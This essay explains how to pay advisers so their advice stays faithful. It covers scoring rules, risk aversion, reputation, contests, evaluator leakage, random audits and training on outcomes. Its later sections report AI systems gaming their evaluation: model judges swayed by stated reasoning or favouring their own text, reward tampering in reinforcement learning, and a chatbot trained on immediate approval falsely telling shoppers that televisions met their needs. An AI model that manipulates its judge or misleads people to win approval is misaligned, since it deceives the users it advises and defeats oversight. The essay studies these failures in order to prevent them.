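The expert must also be willing to take part. Suppose the adviser's family owns the fuel business, so that it gains 8 whenever the farmer protects her crop, with or without advice. The adviser might prefer to say nothing and hope she protects it anyway. To make the adviser willing to take part whatever it expects her to do without advice, the farmer must pay a fixed fee of 38. This leaves the adviser with a total of 8 when it recommends protection, and more when it expects to do better by saying "leave it". Boutilier points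 out that compensation costs little when the expert's interests are small or already agree with the principal's, which is a reason to look for such experts. With several experts, the principal's subsidy apparently has to grow in proportion to their number.

The expert needs to know only that the principal will make the right deduction afterwards, not how she decides. But the principal has to know what each decision is worth to the expert. She can't simply ask, because a lower answer means a smaller deduction. If she knows only that the commission is between 5 and 8, she can deduct 5, and the adviser's threshold is then at least 0.27. More generally, Boutilier proves that if the principal knows every private benefit to within δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or δ if the principal always uses the same point in each range, such as the bottom.

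Boutilier also recommends making the penalty for a misreport steepest near the beliefs at which the principal changes her decision, especially where a wrong decision would harm her most. The frost score already does this, since its only bend is at 0.3.

### An adviser who dislikes risk

At a belief of 0.25, "leave it" has an expected score of −25 and "protect it" has −30. But "protect it" always loses 30, while "leave it" loses 100 one time in four. A cautious adviser may well choose the certain loss, which leaves the farmer 5 worse off on average.

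Economists often describe such an adviser by saying that it maximises the average of −e^(−θx), where x is its payment and θ measures its dislike of risk. Under the frost score, its threshold is then

(e^(30θ) − 1)/(e^(100θ) − 1).

The table applies this kind of calculation to several ways of paying. The "cautious" adviser (θ = 0.01) would pay up to 62 to avoid a coin toss that might cost it 100, and the "very cautious" one (θ = 0.02) would pay up to 72.

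| Payment | Threshold, risk neutral | Cautious | Very cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost score, plus any fixed fee | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Score minus the value of leaving the crop | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| A tenth of the score | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Score plus 50 on frosty nights | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Subtracting the value of the default reverses the error. Recommending "leave it" now earns a certain payment and recommending "protect it" is a gamble, so a risk-averse adviser withholds warnings instead of giving too many. Risk aversion leads to cautious advice only if the contract makes recommending the cautious action the safer choice for the adviser.

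Paying the adviser a tenth of the score nearly removes the distortion, because risk affects people's choices less when the stakes are small. But it also makes a private interest ten times as strong relative to the payment, so an adviser who earns commission on protection would recommend it every night.

Adding 50 on frosty nights, by contrast, makes the payment for "protect it" 20 with frost and −30 without, and the payment for "leave it" −50 with frost and 0 without. For either recommendation the two payments differ by 50, so neither is much riskier than the other and the adviser can compare the averages.

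No fixed schedule of payments can make the threshold exactly 0.3 for every degree of caution. Liu and Saona (2026) prove in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* that, except for reports of complete certainty, a schedule that is proper at every θ must either ignore the report or pay one amount when the outcome called more likely occurs and a smaller amount when it doesn't. Such a schedule can only have a threshold of one half. Their proof begins with an extremely cautious adviser, who judges each report only by the worst payment it could bring. Every report must therefore have the same worst payment, and the proof then shows that the two better payments, one for each outcome, are also equal.

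If the principal knows θ, she can adjust the payments to suit it. Liu and Saona also show that the best score for rewarding research still bends only at the prior. Caution can raise or lower the amount an adviser will spend on research. In their example, an adviser receives 1 for calling an event correctly, and research raises its chance of being right from 1/2 to 3/4. A risk-neutral adviser would pay up to 0.25 for the research, and a moderately cautious one up to about 0.263, because the research also makes its income less uncertain. An extremely cautious adviser would pay almost nothing, because its call could still be wrong.

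### Paying in lottery tickets

The farmer can avoid the problem by rewarding the adviser with chances to win a fixed prize. The draw has 100 tickets, and the adviser gets 100 plus its score. "Protect it" always earns 70 tickets, while "leave it" earns 100 on a mild night and none on a frosty one. The adviser's overall chance of winning is therefore 0.7 if it says "protect it" and 1 − p if it says "leave it", and these are equal at p = 0.3. If it believes the chance of frost is 0.25, "leave it" gives it a 0.75 chance of winning. It prefers this to 0.7 whether it loves or hates risk, because the only possible outcomes are winning the prize and not winning it.

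The argument assumes that the adviser trusts the draw, cares only about the total chance of winning, and correctly calculates that chance from the weather and the lottery together, which people may not do. In an experiment that Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink published in 1999, participants who earned lottery tickets departed further from maximising expected value than those who earned money. But Hossain and Okui found in 2013 that participants' forecasts were closer to the true probabilities under a lottery version of a scoring rule than under the ordinary quadratic score. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson then reported in 2022 that explaining the incentives of the lottery version made people less truthful, and that their false reports tended towards the middle of the scale. The method removes one theoretical reason to misreport, but a principal who uses it with people should probably test her instructions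 first.

### Why reputation can suppress good proposals

An adviser may care less about today's payment than about what future clients will think. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* adds this concern to its model of a choice between a safe action and a risky project. Advisers differ in ability, and no one, including the adviser, knows how able this one is. Outsiders see whether a proposed project succeeds, but never learn whether a rejected one would have, so success raises the adviser's reputation, failure lowers it, and safe advice leaves it unchanged.

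For an adviser who is only just willing to propose the project, the possible gain and loss in reputation don't cancel out. Outsiders interpret the result in light of all the projects that advisers propose, most of which have better prospects than this one. The adviser knows that its project is more likely to fail than they suppose, so it expects to lose reputation on average. In the paper's numerical example, projects are worth doing if they have at least a 0.5 chance of success, but the adviser proposes only those above about 0.525.

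The cheapest correction in the model is to pay the adviser after a failure, rather than the more obvious bonus for success. Either payment has to be large enough to persuade the marginal adviser, but the organisation also pays it to advisers with stronger projects, who would have proposed them anyway. Those advisers collect a success bonus more often than the marginal adviser does, and a failure payment less often. At the threshold that is best for the organisation in the example, the marginal project has a 0.508 chance of success and the average proposed project has a 0.629 chance, so paying after failure costs about 39 per cent less for the same effect.

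Even so, the organisation should never fully correct the caution. Projects at the break-even point are worth almost nothing, but to include them, the organisation must pay more after every failure. Its best threshold in the example is therefore 0.508 rather than 0.5.

An internal reviewer who sometimes catches bad projects can partly replace the payment if vetoes stay confidential. A public veto harms the adviser's reputation as much as a public failure does, whereas outsiders can't distinguish a confidential veto from safe advice. The advantage is narrow because, in the example, confidential review that catches about 5 per cent of bad projects is enough to remove the excess caution, and stronger review would make the adviser too bold.

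The paper is theoretical, and its result depends on the adviser not knowing its ability. It cites earlier work by Chen in which advisers who know their ability may propose too many risky projects instead. A payment after failure would only give an adviser with no reputation to protect a reason to propose bad projects.

The frost adviser's case is different because neighbours can check either recommendation against the thermometer, so it can't avoid scrutiny by choosing one over the other. But if they count both mistakes equally, concern for its reputation affects its advice in the same way as payment for agreeing with hindsight, with the same threshold of 0.5.

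### Why a prize for the best adviser rewards gambling

Suppose the farmer hires ten advisers and gives a single prize each night to the one with the highest decision-value score, splitting it in a tie. All ten believe frost has a probability of 0.4, so the faithful recommendation is "protect it". If all ten recommend this, each expects a tenth of the prize. If one adviser says "leave it" instead, that adviser wins the whole prize on a mild night, which has a probability of 0.6.

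More advisers will switch until four say "protect it" and six say "leave it". Each then expects a tenth of the prize again, and none can gain by switching. Most advisers then give the worse recommendation, even though they all agree about the weather and would all have been faithful if the farmer had paid them their scores.

The result of the contest, like payment for agreeing with hindsight, doesn't depend on how much is lost through each mistake. An orchardist with a threshold of 0.05 should protect her crop when the chance of frost is 0.06, but ten advisers in a contest would all recommend leaving it unprotected, because a lone warning would win only six times in a hundred. A prize for the best total over a season also distorts advice near the end, because an adviser who is behind can't catch the leader by giving the same advice, and so has to disagree even when it believes the leader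 is right.

The farmer can keep the single prize if she draws the winner by lot. She converts each score to a scale from 0 to 1 by adding 100 and dividing by 100, and sets each adviser's chance of winning at

(1 + its own score − the average score of the others)/10.

These chances are never negative and always add up to 1. An adviser can't affect the others' scores, so it does best by maximising its own expected score, whatever its attitude to risk. At a belief of 0.4, "protect it" has an expected score of 0.7 on the new scale and "leave it" has 0.6, so recommending "leave it" lowers the adviser's chance of winning by one percentage point. The prize would have to be 1,000 to give each of the ten advisers the same margin of 10 that one adviser has under the ordinary score.

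## What if the adviser can influence the recorded outcome?

Suppose the farmer has no thermometer, so a neighbour decides each morning whether there was frost. If he has read the adviser's report, "leave it, the night will stay mild", he might mistake a thin white film on the grass for dew. Suppose the report makes him miss one frost in three. If the adviser believes the chance of frost is 0.4, the chance that the neighbour records one falls to about 0.27. "Leave it" then has an expected score of about −27, which beats −30 for "protect it", but the farmer still loses her crop on four such nights in ten.

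Language models that judge other systems have a similar weakness. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that their verdicts can change when a system's stated reasoning changes, even if its actions and observations stay the same. Della Penna also cites work by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showing that model judges favour text they wrote, so an adviser may benefit from using the same model as its judge.

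A person can change a recorded temperature by warming the thermometer. In April 2026 a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, whose readings settled bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris, recorded two sudden evening spikes. According to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, the second spike took the reading from 16.9 to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, and one trader made more than $21,000 that day. The French forecasting office complained to the police about tampering. The cause was still unconfirmed when Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) covered the case in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*.

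A frost adviser would have a reason to warm the sensor only after saying "leave it". On a frosty night, warming the sensor would then raise the adviser's score from −100 to 0. After "protect it", the score is −30 whatever the sensor shows.

### Keeping the report out of its own evaluation

Della Penna's remedy is settlement factorization. Settlement means working out what the institution owes each adviser. The principal can let an adviser's report influence the decision to any degree, but the adviser's label must satisfy conditional influence-freedom, so the report can't be a direct input to the label.

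Two further rules block indirect ways to influence the recorded outcome. A report can affect the decision and the label only through its hardened record, so persuasive wording that the record leaves out has no effect. Any written explanation of the result must follow from the recorded decision and its sources, so its author can't introduce a different account of what happened.

Della Penna gives the example of a company that wants to move a production software system. Providers submit plans, and the company can use all of them to choose a provider. It then pays according to evidence such as hidden tests, execution logs and later audits. The company would break the rules if it asked one language model to read the plans, choose the provider, judge the work and set the payments. Using a separate model as the judge doesn't help if that model reads the provider's report, a summary the provider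 wrote, or marking criteria the provider can influence.

Factorization does not by itself secure action-neutrality, because the choice of provider still affects which work gets done.

Keeping an adviser's report out of its own label can also strengthen the incentive to report honestly in a large group. In one of Della Penna's examples, two groups of advisers each study one of two hidden facts, and the institution combines the two majority opinions into a single conclusion. Suppose each group has 21 advisers, who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If payments span a range of 100 and depend only on the conclusion and the truth, an adviser loses at most about 3 by reporting the opposite of what it saw, because the other 20 usually settle the majority without it. Paying it 100 for agreeing with the majority of the other 20 raises that loss to about 37. However, everyone giving the same answer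 would then also be an equilibrium, as with the two advisers scored against each other's reports.

### How much can leakage cost?

The separation is rarely perfect. A judge may see a badly redacted transcript, or may have learned from the adviser's earlier writing. To measure the problem, Della Penna compares the label actually used with a reference label that the report can't directly influence. The distance between their probability distributions P and Q is the total variation distance,

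TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.

With two outcomes, this is the difference in the probability of frost. If the neighbour records frost with probability 0.38 when a thermometer would record it with probability 0.40, the distance is 0.02. The leakage, ε, is an upper limit on this distance for every report and every set of signals. The comparison holds the decision fixed, so leakage doesn't count the influence that advice is supposed to have.

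Let L be the most that the payment for any one recommendation can vary with the label. Della Penna proves that leakage reduces the margin for faithful advice by at most 2Lε.

The first step is to fix a recommendation and replace the reference label with the one actually used. This moves probability from some labels to others. The total amount moved is the total variation distance, which is at most ε. Moving one unit of probability changes the expected payment by at most L, so the whole change is at most Lε.

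Now let F° and M° be the expected payments for faithful and misleading advice under the reference label, and F and M the payments under the label actually used. In the worst case, leakage lowers the first payment and raises the second:

F ≥ F° − Lε and M ≤ M° + Lε.

Subtracting gives

F − M ≥ (F° − M°) − 2Lε.

This argument applies to each possible decision separately. Averaging over decisions completes the proof, because leakage affects the label but not the decision. The result requires L to be finite, so it does not cover an uncapped logarithmic score.

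In the frost example, L is 100, so the general bound is 4 if ε is 0.02. At a belief of 0.4, the adviser's margin is 10, so at least 6 of it remains. At a belief of 0.33, the margin is only 3, so the bound doesn't guarantee faithful advice.

The frost table does better than the bound because the score for "protect it" is constant. Leakage can change only the expected score for "leave it", by at most 100 × 0.02 = 2, so the adviser still recommends the better action when the margin is 3. Its threshold stays between 0.28 and 0.32, and the farmer loses at most 2 in expectation by following its advice.

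Leakage also makes some changes to the payment unsafe that were safe before. Under action-neutrality, the farmer could add 500 on every frosty night without changing the advice. But the payment for "protect it" would then vary by 500 and the payment for "leave it" by 400, so the adviser would gain by getting the neighbour to record frost. With the same leakage, the margin could fall by as much as 10 + 8 = 18.

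### A biased judge can do more damage than a manipulated one

Della Penna shows that the factor of two is exact. Suppose a committee decides whether a project succeeded, and an adviser earns 100 for calling the result correctly. The true chance of success is one half, so both calls are worth the same if the label is independent. The payment rule counts a faithful report of "one half" as a call of "fail". With leakage of 0.02, the committee can lean towards success in two ways.

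| Committee | Expected payment for "fail" | Expected payment for "succeed" | Gain from switching to "succeed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Leans towards success only if the adviser predicted it | 50 | 52 | 2 |
| Always leans towards success | 48 | 52 | 4 |

In the second row, the adviser manipulates the label, and faithful advice loses Lε as a result. In the third, it panders to a committee that was already biased, and the loss is the full 2Lε. The biased committee causes this whole loss without the adviser changing any verdict, although the preprint's abstract describes the bound as half manipulation and half pandering.

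Hiding the report from the committee therefore solves only one of the two problems. A committee that is consistently biased towards recording success rewards optimistic advice even if it never reads the advice.

This also limits one of Della Penna's more ambitious results, which gives every scheme a reference label. The institution runs its usual judge on a report drawn at random from a distribution fixed in advance, instead of on the real report. Leakage measured against this "ghost" label is at most twice the smallest leakage that any reference could give. But if the committee is always biased by 0.02, the ghost label is too, so the measured leakage is zero even though the scheme pays advisers to predict the committee's bias. To detect that bias, the principal needs independent evidence of what happened.

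Forecast payments have the same weakness, though it can be hard to see at even odds. With the single-probability Brier penalty multiplied by 100, a forecaster who moves the label's probability from 0.5 to 0.52, and forecasts 0.52, lowers the expected penalty by only 0.04, compared with 1.64 for one who moves it from 0.1 to 0.08 and forecasts 0.08.

### Why larger payments fail and random audits help

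A larger payment can outweigh a fixed commission but not leakage, because the reward for exploiting the judge grows in proportion to the payment. If the company doubles its payment for a correct call, the gain from pandering to the biased committee also doubles, from 4 to 8.

For a payment scaled by c, Della Penna gives the condition

c(m − 2Lε) > D,

where m is the smallest margin and D is the most the adviser could gain from the decision itself. With the frost example's smallest margin of 10 and the fuel merchant's commission of 8, leakage of 0.02 raises the threshold for c from 0.8 to 8/6, or about 1.33. With leakage of 0.05, the bracket is zero and no payment meets the condition. The frost table itself could withstand somewhat more, because only one of its two scores can change.

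The farmer can reduce leakage by auditing at random. With probability a, she pays according to an independent thermometer instead of the neighbour's verdict. The label then differs from the reference only when there is no audit, so the leakage falls to (1 − a)ε. If the general bound is 4, guaranteeing faithful advice at a margin of 3 requires 4(1 − a) < 3, so she must audit more than a quarter of nights. If the neighbour charges 4 for each verdict she uses and each thermometer reading costs 20, the average cost is just over 8 a night.

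The farmer must commit to the audit rate in advance, and the random draw that decides whether she audits must not depend on the report or on her decision. If she audited only surprising advice, the adviser could mislead her whenever its advice looked ordinary. Fining the adviser when the neighbour and the thermometer disagree is risky, because the two measurements can differ by chance even if nobody has tampered with them.

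If the adviser can tolerate risk, the farmer can spend less by paying a fixed fee on unaudited nights and using the score only on audited ones. The neighbour's verdict never affects the payment, so leakage no longer requires a minimum audit rate. If she audits one night in ten and multiplies the score by ten, she keeps the original expected margin, spends an average of 2 a night on the thermometer, and doesn't need the neighbour. The disadvantage is that a few nights carry very large payments, as with an oracle that earns rewards only for erased answers.

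### What tests exist?

The 2Lε bound and the audit formula are mathematical results, and Della Penna's preprint reports no experiments testing them on working systems. One proposed test would show a judge more and more of an adviser's report while holding the decision fixed, then compare the lost margin with the bound.

Such tests can find leakage, but when labels are complex, no practical number of trials can show that it is below a given level. Della Penna suggests differential privacy instead, which limits how much any change to the report can alter the probability of each label. If no change can multiply a probability by more than e^δ, the leakage is at most 1 − e^(−δ), or about 0.02 when δ is 0.02.

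Adding noise can provide this guarantee, but where it is added matters. Suppose the company reverses the committee's verdict at random one time in four. This halves the report's effect on the verdict, but it also halves the effect of whether the project succeeded, so the rewards for accuracy and manipulation shrink by the same proportion. To reduce the reward for manipulation by a larger proportion, the noise must obscure what the committee learns from the report more than it obscures the other evidence.

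An older way to stop an action from influencing its own rating does have experimental support. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a system that takes one action and gets a supervisor's rating of another. The system draws both actions independently from its current policy for choosing actions, and it learns only from the rating.

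Suppose useful work deserves a rating of 5, while pressing a button deserves a 1 but adds 10 to the next rating, whatever the question. Under ordinary training, pressing the button gets 11 and useful work gets 5. If the system presses the button half the time under decoupled approval, questions about useful work get an average rating of 10 and questions about the button get 6. The tampering raises both averages by 5, so useful work still rates higher and the system learns to do it.

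In simulated 3D environments, standard methods led to tampering, while decoupled approval avoided it and still performed well. The proof holds only if tampering adds the same amount to every rating, so it doesn't cover an adviser that persuades its supervisor to favour one particular recommendation, which is the main danger with written advice.

### Training on consequences instead of approval

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. People usually rate an answer before they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens if the rating comes after the outcome instead.

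In their main experiment, a chatbot advised shoppers. It could see the features of three products, while the shopper had to ask about them. A shopper who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one whose purchase failed to meet a stated requirement got −1. Otherwise, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

In training, a larger language model played the shopper, simulated the outcome and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 comparisons for each task. Some chatbots learned from comparisons made right after the conversation, and others from comparisons made after the shopper knew whether the purchase met the requirement.

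With one small model and one standard training method, training on immediate approval produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71, so shoppers would have done better on average to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had the resolution the shopper wanted. Training with hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18.

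The team then tried chatbots based on another small model with 200 people, who made the same kind of choices in an online study.

| Measure | Trained on immediate approval | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that immediate approval can reward misleading advice, but the study covered only ten simple scenarios with prepared answers. People who didn't buy anything also learned nothing more, so their later ratings couldn't reflect a missed opportunity.

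A simulator's errors can give the chatbot a reason to mislead, even if the simulator doesn't see the chatbot's answers. If the simulator always overstates how well one brand works, for example, the chatbot can get a higher reward by recommending that brand. Liang and colleagues argue that such errors create no reason to mislead, but Della Penna's biased committee shows why this is too strong. The evaluator still considers the conversation when giving the later rating, so wording can also affect the reward. In practice, using a less accurate simulator, the chatbot's own small model, lowered utility only slightly, from 0.18 to 0.12.

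Longer training may make simulator errors more serious. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) found that a fixed model for predicting outcomes gave useful feedback at first but became less reliable as the system it was training changed. Simulated people are another source of error. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites studies in which they were too cooperative and in which customer groups differed less than in real life.

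Other researchers avoid simulated outcomes by training advisers for AI agents, whose tasks they can run to the end. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) rewards an adviser according to the advised model's result. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, extend the idea to tasks with many steps. They stop an agent partway through a task, generate 16 pieces of advice, and let the agent continue separately with each one. They reward the adviser when the agent succeeds, and leave the agent itself unchanged.

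On questions that required combining several passages, the agent succeeded 21.6 per cent of the time alone, 23.3 per cent with the adviser before it was trained, and 46.9 per cent with the adviser after training. The trained adviser also helped larger agents it had never worked with, raising one agent's success rate from 38.6 to 51.0 per cent. The gains were less reliable elsewhere. On one web-search benchmark, an adviser trained on the supplied passages reduced another agent's success rate from 48.8 to 44.5 per cent.

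Because this training rewards what the agent achieves after reading the advice, an adviser can raise its score by being easier to follow as well as by being right. Polezhaev and colleagues warn that on very short tasks, the adviser may learn to solve the problem itself and tell the agent to copy the answer. The experiments don't show how the method would work with people, who can't repeat the same decision 16 times.

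### A perfect record with the wrong value table

Even with perfect labels, the score can reward bad advice if the value table omits something the principal cares about. Suppose the farmer's heaters also make smoke that she would pay 15 to avoid, but she left it out of the table. Protection really costs her 45, so she should use it only when the chance of frost exceeds 0.45. The adviser's threshold is still 0.3. At a belief of 0.4, it recommends protection and earns its full margin of 10, but the farmer expects to lose 5 by following the advice.

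The leakage here is zero, and the remedies for leakage don't help. Audits confirm that the temperature is correct, and a larger payment strengthens the incentive to give the wrong advice. Della Penna acknowledges that a factorized scheme can "faithfully implement a bad constitution", where the constitution is the scheme's published rules and objectives.

Small errors in the table do limited harm. If every entry is within h of its true value, each action's expected value is also within h of the truth, so the recommended action is at most 2h worse than the best one. In the smoke example, only the entries for protection are wrong, so the farmer loses at most 15, at a belief of 0.3.

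The shopping experiment also used a simplified measure of value. A television that met the shopper's one requirement at the lowest price had a utility of 1, however poor its other features were. A chatbot could therefore get a perfect score for recommending a television that the shopper would dislike.

Della Penna recommends writing concerns such as fairness and legal limits into the rules for the decision. That can stop the principal from acting on bad advice, but the adviser will keep giving it until the value table changes too. If the farmer bans heaters on still nights because of the smoke but leaves the table unchanged, the adviser still earns more by recommending heaters on those nights whenever it puts the chance of frost above 0.3.
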